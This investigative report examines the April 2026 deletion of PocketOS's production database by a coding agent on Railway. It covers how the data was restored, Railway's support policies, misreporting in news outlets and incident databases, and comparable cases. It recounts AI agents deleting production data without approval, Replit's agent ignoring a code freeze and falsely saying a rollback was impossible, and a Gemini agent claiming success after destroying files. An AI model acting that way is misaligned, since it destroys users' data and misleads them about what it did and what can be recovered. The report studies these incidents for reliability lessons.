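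The ticket is not public, so this explanation rests on Cooper's word. It does fit what Crane wrote during the weekend, since a forgotten ticket would have looked to him much like the 30 hours of hedging he complained about. He guessed that Railway either knew the answer was no and was working out how to tell him, or had no way to recover the data and was scrambling to create one.

The day of the week may have delayed Railway's response. When kaioenzo reported a loss in March in *My volume was erased by railway and I lost customer data*, an automatic reply promised an update within one business day. By that standard, a report made on Friday afternoon would get an update by Monday, though Crane may have been entitled to faster support.

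Crane also told ABC News that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out". That is hard to reconcile with Crane's own post, which says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes Cooper's reply. The Rentry copy shows that Cooper had replied by 10:54 a.m. Utah time on Sunday, at least seven hours before Crane announced the recovery. Cooper may have known about the deletion without knowing that nobody was working on it. In a post on Monday, Cooper called it an incident "we saw yesterday", which suggests that Railway's leadership began dealing with it only on Sunday.

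### Which copy Railway restored

Railway's disaster backups, which it keeps in case it loses hardware or a whole data centre, are separate from the volume-level backups that customers schedule. According to Abdelwahab, the old API route that the agent used "performed a cascading delete on the model", so the backups seemed unavailable in Railway's interface. The "model" is probably Railway's record of the volume, not the AI model. A cascading delete removes a record and every record that depends on it.

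Crane believed that the backups were gone because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. The warning he cited about wiping a volume doesn't give the backups' location, but his inference was reasonable because Railway describes the backups as sharing unchanged data with the volume, which they could hardly do from a different storage system.

An earlier post on the company's blog, Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, also supports him. When someone deletes a volume in the dashboard, Railway checks that the user has permission, schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If nobody cancels, the machine that holds the volume runs a recursive "destroy" command in ZFS, its storage software. The command removes the volume and its snapshots. The published code also has a branch that skips the 48-hour wait. If the agent's request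 took that branch and the process finished, PocketOS's own backups were gone by Friday evening, and Railway needed an offsite copy.

But if the backups only looked unavailable, the deletion process had not finished. Railway's support staff described such a case in June, in response to a request to recover a deleted volume (whoszsubham, 2026, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). Railway had already marked the volume as deleted, but the underlying storage might still exist if the system had not yet cleared it, so the storage team went to check.

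Neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab states which copy Railway used, and there are three candidates.

| Possible source | How it could have survived | What would be missing | Available to a customer who had set up no backups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's volume-level backups | the request removed the records but not the stored data | anything newer than the last backup, so up to a day on a daily schedule | no |
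| Railway's disaster backup | it was offsite | anything newer than the last copy, and Railway gives no schedule | yes |
| The deleted volume itself | Railway had not yet cleared the storage | probably nothing | yes, for as long as the storage lasts |

Abdelwahab's post says that Railway "recovered the database" and, several paragraphs later, that disaster backups exist, but it doesn't say that Railway used one to restore PocketOS. Many readers inferred that it did. That is the most natural reading, because there is little other reason to describe such backups in a post about this incident. Leib's report that the team restored "PocketOS' backups" would fit the company's own volume-level backups just as well.

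### How complete the restore was

Only Abdelwahab said that PocketOS got back "all their data". Cooper said that Railway had "restored the users data", and Crane announced that it had "recovered the data". Tom's Hardware relied on these statements when it wrote that the data was back "apparently in full". No outside engineer appears to have compared the restored database with any other data, and no rental business has confirmed that its bookings returned.

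Railway has not published the age of the restored copy either. If it came from a backup, "all" may mean everything in the backup, which could lack most of a working day's data. For example, the daily backups described in *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* (mycal2, 2026) ran at 03:17 UTC, which is 9:17 p.m. in Utah. On the same schedule, PocketOS's last backup would have run on Thursday evening, 15 to 21 hours before the deletion, and Friday's bookings would have been missing.

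Crane's silence is some evidence against a large gap. He had been quick to list Railway's faults on Saturday, and he would have noticed a missing week. His silence is weaker evidence against a gap of a few hours, because his customers had spent the weekend rebuilding recent bookings from payments and emails and might have filled a small gap without realising the restore had left one. By Tuesday Crane was also on good terms with Railway and working with Cooper on improvements, so he had less reason to complain.

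### What Railway had been telling other customers

On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer made the same mistake with the same command, volumeDelete. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer deleted one, which turned out to hold the production data, then asked Railway for anything from before 20:40 UTC that day, even "a block-level snapshot or backup from your infrastructure".

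A Railway employee, sam-a, replied that volumeDelete "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period" and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Sam-a did not mention disaster backups. Antjanlaban did not post again, and Railway's system later marked the thread as solved because it was inactive.

Railway gave other customers more definite answers. In March, grygoriiperkhun9075 (2026) asked for help recovering files lost after a subscription expired (*Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*). An employee named chandrika replied that beyond the 48-hour window "we do not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes". In April, yestheboxer lost about 5 gigabytes of data when a new copy of the database program started up over the old one (*Redeploying a timescale image caused my volume to be wiped!*). Yestheboxer had generated the data with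 a language model and expected to pay thousands of dollars to recreate it. Sam-a replied, "We do not maintain infrastructure-level snapshots of volumes."

Abdelwahab's post contradicts both employees, since it describes offsite copies that Railway keeps for everyone. The employees may have meant copies that a customer can ask for. Disaster backups might also copy whole machines, so an engineer would have to spend time extracting one customer's volume. Or the support staff may not have known about the backups. That would partly explain Crane's experience that weekend, because a support engineer who believed no such copies existed would have had nothing to offer him until someone more senior stepped in.

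Some of Railway's refusals read more like policy than inability. In late 2025, booksmartconsultancyltd wrote in *Request for Backup Retrieval of an Accidental Deletion* that they had wiped a volume, and offered to pay for the recovery or upgrade their plan. Brody, a Railway employee, declined and said there could be no further appeal. In early 2026, davidmreed reported in *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply* that he had lost a volume through Terraform, a tool that sets up servers from a written description. He was told that Railway was "unable to recover volume data from user-initiated deletions". PocketOS's deletion was user-initiated in the same sense, because PocketOS's own agent sent the request with the company's token.

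### Customers who asked for the PocketOS treatment

In early May, someone or something ran a command that removed every table from a customer's production database, including the bookings and financial records of a children's science education business. The customer, docrocket-mad (2026), reported the loss 20 minutes later in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. After a first refusal, they cited Abdelwahab's post as a precedent and asked for "the same disaster-snapshot check".

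Someone replied that the cases were "two very different scenarios". PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume, and Railway keeps safeguards for infrastructure events like that ("a snapshot, in this case"). Docrocket-mad's volume was intact, and the command had run inside the database, where Railway cannot undo individual queries. The thread does not show who wrote the reply. It may have been a volunteer, because Railway had opened the thread to the community with a $20 bounty.

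Docrocket-mad accepted the distinction, but recovering the tables didn't require undoing a query. A copy of the disk from that morning would have contained them, however they were later removed. Railway may have good reasons not to search its disaster backups every time a customer runs the wrong command, such as cost or the privacy of other customers' data. But those are reasons for a policy, and according to the answer, willingness to help had nothing to do with it. The distinction also doesn't explain antjanlaban's case, in which the customer had deleted a volume through the API, just as PocketOS's agent did.

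Later requests met the same refusal. In *Production Data Loss*, yura250292 (2026) described emptying a production database on 22 May by pointing a Prisma command at it. The user asked for an infrastructure snapshot or, failing that, a forensic recovery, because the deleted data was probably still on the disk, and was told that Railway does not restore data after "user-initiated actions like this". In *backupp*, agustinsperonifx-ship-it (2026) described emptying every table of a business's only database and getting the same answer from Railway's support bot in June.

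The policy also applied when Railway's own agent was at fault. In July, denseflux (2026) described such a case in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*. The user had asked the assistant in Railway's dashboard to install LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to AI models. The assistant connected it to the production database instead of a new one, and LiteLLM overwrote the data. The bot replied that the policy covers "actions taken by the Agent on your behalf". Yet Railway restored PocketOS's data, even though an outside agent had caused that loss.

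Two later customers asked whether hidden copies existed, and neither got a direct answer. In *Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project*, santiago-restrepo (2026), who had let a subscription lapse, asked in August for any copy at all, "even a stale snapshot". The bot said the data was not available "through any customer-facing recovery path". In September, pernorrgren asked in *Volume data loss* whether Railway kept a copy that customers could not see, and was told only that Railway could not provide recovery for data lost inside a working volume. Both replies would be accurate even if Railway had a disaster backup of the volume.

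Railway did carry out an exceptional recovery for one customer, mycal2, who ran a website for dental practices. Mycal2's production database was empty, and the backups from 24 and 25 April could not be restored because a fault in Railway's software kept discarding the restored volume. On 20 June, staff told mycal2 that the backups were intact. Five days later they said that the backups had always been empty, because something had deleted the rows before Railway made the oldest backup. Railway's engineers had therefore rebuilt the records from deleted data still on the disk. They recovered nine dental practices with their reviews and bookings, but not some of the photo galleries and opening hours.

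This was almost exactly the forensic recovery that yura250292 had asked for a month earlier. It shows that Railway can retrieve data deleted inside a database, at least sometimes and with a lot of work. The two requests differed mainly in who was at fault. Railway admitted that it had caused the restore fault, apologised for ten days of silence and gave mycal2 $50 in credit.

PocketOS's case falls between the two. Its own agent sent the request, but Railway's old route carried it out without the delay the dashboard offered, and Cooper said publicly that this should not be possible. PocketOS also had an audience of millions. Publicity is an obvious explanation for the different treatment, and antjanlaban's case is the best evidence for it, but two cases aren't enough to separate its effect from that of Cooper's personal involvement.

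The forum is a poor guide to how often Railway recovers data. Customers who get their data back through an emailed link have no reason to post. Private tickets do not appear there, and PocketOS's recovery was handled through direct messages. A public thread that ended in refusal may also have continued elsewhere. sam-a told antjanlaban that he was "responding here as well", and antjanlaban's duplicate request, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, has no replies, so the other exchange probably took place privately.

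The label "solved" means little, since Railway's system applies it after a period of silence and customers can apply it themselves. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's assistant had deleted a disk holding 400 megabytes of production backups, but closed the thread before anyone replied. Reports of loss can also be mistaken. Kaioenzo's usage chart showed zero because of a display fault, but the volume had never been empty. Railway's answers are not always right either. Its bot told denseflux that the cheaper Hobby plan included backups, and withdrew the claim only after denseflux posted a screenshot showing otherwise.

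The threads show that Railway usually said no publicly to recovery requests, both before and after April 2026. They can't be used to calculate a recovery rate or to rule out that Railway repeated the rescue in private.

### The new grace period and its gaps

Railway's main repair was to the API. Abdelwahab wrote on 28 April that all deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard. Cooper called the old route a "legacy endpoint", though ten days before the deletion Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still explained how to delete volumes this way, with a one-line warning that it would "permanently delete the volume and all its data".

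By August, some customers had mistaken the new delay for a fault. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) reported trying to delete an unused volume in six ways, including volumeDelete and Railway's command-line tool. Each attempt appeared to succeed, but the volume remained. The bot explained that one of the attempts had worked and that the volume was in a 48-hour window that nobody could shorten. Because alfer-svg had also tried the dashboard, it is unclear from the thread which attempt started the window. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon described the same behaviour after using only the API and the command-line tool, as expected if the change works.

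The delay might not cover every kind of deletion. On 18 June, almost two months after the change, whoszsubham used the command-line tool to delete some empty projects and also deleted a live one. Its volume held the settings and records of whoszsubham's customers, which were online shops. A Railway employee replied that deletions from the command line or the API "take effect immediately and permanently". Either the new delay applied to volumes but not to whole projects, or the employee was describing the old rules. Railway closed the thread about two days later without posting what its storage team had found.

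Wiped volumes are another gap in recovery. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had replaced a volume by accident. Railway replied that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period, but that there is "no path forward" for a wiped one. An agent trying to repair a database could plausibly delete or wipe a volume.

A customer also has to use the window correctly. Railway emails the workspace's administrators a restoration link that cancels the deletion. *Postgres DB Recovery* (shawn-gay, 2026) is a thread from a user who deleted the wrong volume on 5 May. The bot pointed to that email, and the user marked the thread as solved the same day. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), posted anonymously in July, describes a team that could still see its deleted volume and the date it would disappear. The team tried to recover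 the volume by attaching it to another service. The command reported success, but the data remained inaccessible because a soft-deleted volume is frozen until someone uses the link. The team lost the data, which was only for development.

Crane knew about the deletion within ten minutes, so he could have used the link to cancel it on Friday afternoon, provided that he found the email. Waiting for Railway's support would have been risky, because a ticket that lapsed as his did could have used up the whole grace period. A grace period that began between noon and 6 p.m. on Friday would have ended between noon and 6 p.m. on Sunday, and Crane did not announce the recovery until 6 p.m. at the earliest.

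### Backups, tokens and agents since April

Abdelwahab wrote that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups, but did not say for how long. The copy of Railway's backup page from 4 December 2026 does not mention a delay and still has the sentence that Crane quoted in April. Railway goes further in its Postgres guide, telling customers that volume-level backups do not protect them "against deleting the volume itself". Either the guide is out of date or Railway does not want customers to rely on the delay.

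The two pages also disagree about what happens to newer backups when a customer restores an older one. According to the guide, the restoration removes them, but according to the backup page, they stay with the previous volume, which remains in the project. A customer who restores the wrong day's backup would need to know which is true.

Railway promised only to "take another look" at the page where customers create tokens, so that a token's level of access would be obvious. There is little sign of a larger change, and Railway still had no read-only tokens in August.

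Cooper had advertised a product called Guardrails as "very topical" on the Monday after the deletion. Abdelwahab's post the next day listed the two restrictions it then offered, which stop team members from creating public web addresses on Railway's domain and from opening certain public network connections. Neither restriction covers deletion or applies to administrators, so Guardrails would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's data.

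Abdelwahab also encouraged customers to use Railway's own tools for agents instead of the raw API. The dashboard assistant stages every destructive operation for the user to review, and the server through which outside agents connect uses short-lived tokens, limited to projects the user picks. Abdelwahab concluded that with this server "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". Short-lived tokens are safer than a permanent one in a file, because an agent cannot come across them by accident weeks later. Abdelwahab's confidence is harder to justify. Denseflux lost a database to the dashboard assistant three months later, and a review step may not have helped, since the assistant had only entered the wrong database address in a new program's settings, which does not look destructive until the program starts.

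Railway's current documentation does not mention the disaster backups, which Abdelwahab presented as protection for every customer. The backup page and Postgres guide describe only the copies that customers set up or make themselves. *Using Volumes*, as it stood on 5 December, refers readers to the backup page and does not mention deletion. Railway does not document how often it makes the disaster backups, how long it keeps them or when a customer may ask for one.

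## How news reports, incident databases and papers recorded the data loss

Since Sunday 26 April, Crane and Railway have told the public that PocketOS got all its data back. Some accounts of the deletion available today agree, but others say that the company lost three months of data or that Railway rescued a three-month-old backup.

The other two accounts came from Crane's Saturday post, in which he wrote that his customers were operational "with significant data gaps". That was true at the time. He announced the recovery 30 to 36 hours later in a short, separate post, which many writers missed or misunderstood.

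### Three versions of the ending

Several outlets described the loss as though it were final. They include Computing, Cyber Security News, Tom's Hardware in its first article, and two American technology sites, HotHardware (*Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*) and eWeek (*Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*).

Other outlets reported that the data was recovered, including PC Gamer, Futurism and The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. Wicho (2026) reported the same in Spanish on 4 May, in *Cruce de cables*. Tom's Hardware reported the recovery in a later article, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), but did not correct its first.

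Two outlets conflated the interim restore with the full restore. Decrypt, which covers technology and cryptocurrency news, wrote that Railway had recovered the three-month-old backup. TechRepublic made the same mistake in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

| Outlet | Wording about the data | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, first article | "irretrievable destruction" | permanent loss |
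| Computing | "wiping out months of important consumer data" | permanent loss |
| HotHardware | "losing an estimated three months of data" | permanent loss |
| eWeek | "a major data gap" and "weeks of cleanup" | permanent loss |
| Cyber Security News | the "most recent recoverable snapshot" was three months old | permanent loss |
| The Verge | "eventually recovered" | full recovery |
| Futurism | old backup first, then Railway "restored all the data" | full recovery |
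| PC Gamer | Railway recovered "a more recent backup" | full recovery |
| Tom's Hardware, second article | restored "apparently in full" | full recovery |
| Wicho | a loss "afortunadamente temporal" (fortunately temporary) | full recovery |
| Decrypt | Railway recovered the three-month-old backup | blend |
| TechRepublic | "significant" gaps remained after recovery | blend |

Decrypt's version may mislead readers more than a plain report of loss would. It looks up to date because it includes Railway's rescue, but readers who believe it will think the rescue brought back only January's data and that later bookings are gone. TechRepublic's sentence is accurate if "recovery" means PocketOS's return to service on the old copy, but readers who have heard that Railway later recovered the data will probably take it to mean the full restore and conclude that this was incomplete.

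### How the errors arose

Publication before Sunday evening probably explains fewer of the errors than one would expect, because the gap between Crane's two posts fell on a weekend. Tom's Hardware wrote in its second article that the first had appeared "earlier this week". The second article discusses Railway's blog post of Tuesday 28 April, so the first appeared on Sunday at the earliest and quite possibly on Monday, after Crane had announced the recovery. eWeek described the rental businesses' weekend in the past tense, which also suggests that it published on Monday or later.

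These outlets seem to have worked from Crane's first post without checking what he had written since. Cyber Security News, for example, dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane's post is dated 25 April and places the deletion "yesterday afternoon", so the writer apparently worked out the right weekday but used the post's date. The article also describes the rebuilding of bookings in the present tense, as Crane had.

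Some news reports also dropped a qualifier. Crane wrote that the agent had deleted "all volume-level backups", a phrase that doesn't cover the January copy or anything Railway kept offsite. Notebookcheck, a site that reviews laptops, changed this to "every backup", and Computing changed it to "all of PocketOS's backups". Neither can be literally true, since PocketOS was back in service on a backup by Saturday. A reader who believes that every copy is gone has no reason to look for news of a recovery.

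Some outlets borrowed from one another. Tom's Hardware summarised Crane's demands as "stricter confirmations, scopable API tokens, proper backups, simple recovery procedures" and better-behaved agents. PC Gamer lists the first four in the same words and order, so its writer very probably used the Tom's Hardware article. But the writer added that Railway had eventually recovered the data. Borrowing spread the outdated account of data loss only when writers did not check for later news.

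The blended version probably arose from confusion over the word "backup". For several days, the January backup was the only one whose age anyone had published. A reporter who knew of only one surviving backup, and then learned that Railway had recovered the data, could easily have assumed that the data came from that backup. Railway did not say which copy it had restored, which made the mistake easier.

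### The incident databases

Researchers and officials search incident databases for years after people stop reading the news articles. Two databases with entries on the PocketOS outage give different accounts of how it ended.

The OECD entry, dated 27 April, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. Crane's phrase was "significant data gaps". "Loss" sounds permanent, whereas a gap in Saturday's records is compatible with a recovery on Sunday. The OECD wording may have come from Crane through a news article, or the resemblance may be a coincidence.

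According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, which links to the OECD's monitor, the monitor automatically collects and classifies incidents from news sources in real time. An automatic system that summarised the first articles would have found little in them except the data loss. The monitor's entry also files PocketOS under real estate, another sign of automation, presumably because its summary calls the company's product a "rental management platform".

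The recovery would not change the OECD's decision to class the event as an incident rather than a hazard, its term for harm that might happen. The OECD based that decision partly on the loss of reservations and customer records, but the disruption at the rental counters would be enough on its own. The entry's description of the harm does need correcting, because on 20 November, almost seven months after the full restore, it still did not mention a recovery.

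The monitor had made a similar error in March. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev, founder of the education site DataTalks.Club, "lost 2.5 years of data". Early publication cannot explain this error, because the entry is dated 7 March and Grigorev had the data back a day after the deletion in February.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, with a named editor for each incident. Its summary of the PocketOS case ends with the statement that Railway "helped recover data and patch safeguards". This is correct but doesn't specify whether Railway recovered all the data, part of it, or only the January copy that Decrypt described.

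In May, the AI Incident Database had one report on the incident, an article by PC Gamer, and already mentioned the recovery. The article describes the recovery but no new safeguards, so the editor must have had at least one other source for the safeguards. By June, the database's *PocketOS* page listed three reports, with the addition of the first Tom's Hardware article and one by Cyber Security News, both of which treat the data as lost. The page does not list the second Tom's Hardware article, and the editor's note links only to Crane's first post.

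As a result, the summary reports a recovery but two of the three articles beneath it do not, so a researcher who reads all three and accepts the majority account will be less well informed than one who reads only the summary.

None of these records has a visible correction. Tom's Hardware's first article had no update note on 1 December, even though the outlet had reported the recovery in April. A note added now might not appear in the AI Incident Database, which keeps its own copy of the text.

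### Papers published between June and November

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a technical review from August, opens a chapter on limiting agents' access with an unnamed case from spring 2026. Jarmak writes that an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds and that the backups "could not be recovered" because the same credentials gave access to both the database and the backup store.

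This is almost certainly PocketOS. Jarmak's source is a post of 12 May on r/devops, a Reddit forum for people who run software systems, with a title beginning "AI agent wiped Railway DB in 9 seconds". The poster also asks in the title about dangerous "curl" calls, and PocketOS's agent had used curl, a program for sending web requests. A second nine-second deletion at the same provider within three weeks would be a remarkable coincidence, though the poster could have been another Railway customer who had a very similar accident.

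Railway had restored PocketOS's data 16 days before the Reddit post. Jarmak's references for the case include neither Crane's posts nor Railway's, so either the Reddit post or Jarmak's summary of it left out the recovery. Jarmak warns readers that the account is self-reported, but it was second-hand if the poster was only discussing Crane's story.

Jarmak also gives a different cause, a credential that two separate systems accepted, and writes of deleting the backup "after deleting production". PocketOS's agent had sent only one request, to delete the volume. Giving the backup store its own password would fix the flaw Jarmak describes, but it might not have helped PocketOS if Railway's system still removed the backups whenever someone deleted the volume.

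*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, November 2026) names PocketOS, cites Crane and Cooper, and reports, by contrast, that the provider recovered the data "from its own backups". The paper is right about the recovery because its sources date from after Sunday evening, but those sources are less definite about where the recovered data came from.

The two publications reach nearly the same conclusion from opposite accounts of how the outage ended. Jarmak recommends that no credential available to an agent be able to delete recovery material. Kaya and colleagues observe that in PocketOS's case and two others, a layer the agent could not reach saved the data. If Railway did use an offsite copy, what actually happened supports Jarmak's advice better than the mistaken account does, because it is an example of the protection working.

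*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, an insurance paper from June 2026, includes "PocketOS's own data and revenue" in the company's losses. This is not necessarily a mistake, since an insurer might pay for the work of rebuilding records even if the originals are recovered two days later. But under the paper's assessment, a better risk rating depends partly on the provider storing backups away from the production system, and Abdelwahab had already described such backups in April. The assessment seems to rest mainly on Crane's first account.

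### How much the later accounts add

Some accounts also got other details wrong. Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American group that supports journalists, wrote that the agent had deleted PocketOS's production code, when it had deleted the database. In September, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) described the Railway token as a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. A reader relying on that account would look to Amazon instead of Railway for information about the recovery.

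Errors in incident records are common. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI systems to check 253 records of incidents involving AI agents against the most detailed source available. They confirmed 168 records as written and corrected 76 (30 per cent), usually because a number, date or model name was wrong. Two records contradicted their sources, and 7 remained unconfirmed. The team's own search programs had gathered the records, so these figures do not measure the accuracy of the OECD's monitor or the AI Incident Database.

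Their method would also need care with PocketOS. Crane's first post is probably the most detailed account of the deletion, but it is out of date on the point in dispute. A checker who compared the OECD's entry with that post alone might well have confirmed the entry.

Later accounts show that the version in which the data was lost reached the trade press, an intergovernmental monitor and a technical monograph. Because the 12 articles in the table are not a random sample, they cannot establish which version most readers saw.

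The news reports, incident databases and papers provide almost no independent evidence about the restored database. The articles that report a full recovery ultimately rely on Crane or on people at Railway. The articles that report a permanent loss are not evidence against the recovery, because they rely on a statement that Crane replaced on Sunday. To check whether the restore was complete, someone would have to compare the restored reservations with records held outside Railway, such as Stripe's list of payments for 24 April.

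## How other data deleted by AI agents came back, and what experiments show

In February 2026, an AI agent destroyed the systems behind DataTalks.Club, Alexey Grigorev's education site, including its database. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, recovered the database about a day later. Grigorev then checked the table of course answers and found 1,943,200 rows, according to a summary of his account on BestHub. PocketOS does not appear to have published a count of its restored records.

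### Two earlier recoveries

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev says he was moving a different website to AWS when the accident happened. He was using Terraform, which keeps a file listing the systems it manages. According to Gruntwork, which sells Terraform tools, the agent replaced the current list with an older one that included the real production systems. Grigorev then let the agent run the command that destroys everything on the list, believing the list covered only temporary duplicates. The command removed the database, the servers, the load balancers and the private network. Deleting the database also deleted its automated backups.

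This is the closest known parallel to PocketOS. In both cases one command removed the database together with its ordinary backups, and the customer had to ask the provider for help. Grigorev could see no remaining snapshots in his account, so he upgraded his support plan, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. AWS staff then found a snapshot that customers cannot see. The main difference is that Grigorev had approved the command, whereas nobody at PocketOS approved deleting the volume. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he takes responsibility instead of blaming the AI.

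His row count is better evidence than anything public about PocketOS. BestHub puts the platform's course data at about 1.9 million rows before the deletion, so nearly all of it must have come back. But that earlier count is approximate, so a few hours of students' answers may have been missing.

The other well-known recovery took place in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the hosting company Replit. Although he had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, the agent deleted his production database. It told him that a rollback to an earlier saved state was impossible. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and got his data back.

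Kaya and colleagues cite two posts that Lemkin made on X on 18 July. Their ID numbers, decoded in the same way as those of Crane's posts, show that he made them a little over 11 hours apart. If the first post reported the deletion and the second the rollback, Lemkin had his data back within about half a day of going public. He could use the rollback feature himself without waiting for Replit, whereas Crane had no such feature on Friday afternoon and had to wait for Railway.

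The agent's false statement could have harmed Lemkin more than the deletion did. If he had believed it, he would have started rebuilding and might have overwritten what the rollback needed. Some of Railway's support staff had also told customers that the company kept no copies of volumes. An agent's opinion on whether data is recoverable is even less reliable than a support engineer's, since the agent may know nothing about the provider's systems.

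Vanlightly also describes a case that ended worse, in which a user trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and moved each file to a location that did not exist, which destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder that had never been created. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should not depend on the agent, because the false assumption that caused the damage also prevents the agent from repairing it.

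### Deletions by people

People were accidentally deleting production databases long before AI agents did. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code, meant to empty the data folder of a secondary database server but ran the command on the primary one. The command deleted most of about 300 gigabytes before the engineer stopped it. GitLab explained in its post-mortem that its regular backups had been failing unnoticed. It restored the data from a snapshot that an engineer had taken about six hours earlier to load into the staging environment. Copying the data back from staging took about 18 hours, and GitLab lost the changes that users had made to the database since the snapshot.

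A less publicized case resembles PocketOS's situation on the Saturday of its outage. In 2025, a user of re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, reported accidentally destroying a production database through a misconfigured Terraform setup. The automated backups were gone too, apparently because someone had set their retention to zero days. The only surviving snapshot, from 6 March, restored without trouble but left four months of data missing. The user had not yet opened a support ticket, so AWS may have found something later.

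The loss of a television edit, reported in October 2026, was probably another of these human errors. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had erased the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* after the production company Mastiff gave it access to the server. Örn (2026) wrote in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* on 14 October that the broadcaster TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing of an AI agent. TV4 then investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that a backup also failed but the raw footage survived. Editors have to cut the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

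TV4 has not published its investigation, and both the broadcaster and its supplier would have reason not to admit to a runaway agent. Still, a named programme director's account is better evidence than claims from anonymous sources.

| Case | Who or what deleted it | What was deleted | What survived | Recovery time | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, January 2017 | engineer | most of the main database | snapshot made for staging | about 18 hours | about 6 hours of changes |
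| SaaStr, July 2025 | Replit's agent | production database | Replit's rollback copy | probably under a day | none reported |
| Gemini CLI user, 2025 | Google's agent | files in one folder | no copy reported | no recovery reported | the files |
| re:Post user, 2025 | faulty Terraform setup | production database | manual snapshot from March | not stated | 4 months at the time of the post |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | agent, with the owner's approval | database, servers and automated backups | hidden snapshot at AWS | about 24 hours | none reported |
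| PocketOS, April 2026 | Cursor | volume and its backups | January copy, then data held at Railway | 48 to 60 hours for the full restore | none, according to Railway |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | a person, according to TV4 | finished edit of a season | raw footage | months | the edit, but not the footage |

### Which copies survived

Kaya and colleagues group PocketOS with SaaStr and DataTalks.Club because a layer the agent could not reach saved the data in all three cases. These cases suggest but do not establish a general rule that deleted data can be recovered when a copy is out of reach of the credentials used to delete it.

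The DataTalks.Club case offers the strongest support for that rule because it allows a comparison between snapshots of the same database. The snapshots Grigorev could manage from his AWS account disappeared with the database, but AWS still had one that he could not see. PocketOS may be a second example, if Railway restored its data from an offsite disaster backup.

The other cases show that the rule is too strict. GitLab's engineers could reach the staging server, and presumably could have wiped it too. The re:Post user's snapshot sat in the same AWS account as the database. *rds snapshots*, the British Ministry of Justice's guide to Amazon's database service, explains why it survived. Deleting a database also deletes its automated snapshots, but manual ones stay until someone deletes them separately. In both cases the copy survived because the command someone ran did not delete it, although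 the same credentials probably could have.

A copy therefore survives a bad command if the command does not reach it. Separate credentials help protect the copy from the commands that follow. An engineer who wipes the wrong server usually realises the mistake and stops, as GitLab's did. An agent may not realise that anything is wrong (the Gemini agent reported success after losing every file), and it may go on to clean up what is left, including the last good copy.

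Storing a backup away from the original data does not help if the copy is bad or old. GitLab had set up several kinds of backup, but the one that worked was available only because of lucky timing. The re:Post user's snapshot and PocketOS's January copy were both safe, but they were four and three months out of date. Without Railway's help, PocketOS would have ended up in nearly the same position as the re:Post user.

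### Why the famous cases may mislead

The data was restored after all three of the best-known deletions by AI agents, but this is weak evidence about what happens to an ordinary customer. Even if the three cases were a random sample, a true recovery rate of only 37 per cent would produce three recoveries about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05).

These cases are not a random sample. Lemkin and Grigorev already had audiences, and Crane gained an audience of millions within days. An audience can put pressure on a provider, as it may have done at Railway. Owners may also be more willing to write about a deletion if they recovered the data. Suppose, for illustration, that agents delete 100 databases and the owners recover 40. If a quarter of the owners who recover their data write about it, but only one in 20 of the others do, readers will see 10 recoveries and 3 losses. The recovery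 rate would appear to be 77 per cent instead of 40.

Outcomes were worse in public complaints. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, mostly from GitHub, where users report software faults. Among cases with a known outcome, 31 per cent were easy to repair and 29 per cent took considerable effort. The other 40 per cent could not be fully repaired, with everything lost in 23 per cent of cases and part lost in 17 per cent.

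This figure is biased too, because people who have lost their work have more reason to complain. It also includes leaked passwords, which a backup cannot fix, and it mostly concerns files on people's own computers, where no hosting company has a spare copy. The true recovery rate for hosted databases could be well above or below 60 per cent. But the reports show that unrecovered losses are common enough to make the three recoveries look unrepresentative. Railway's support forum also suggests this, since the company usually refused requests there to recover data.

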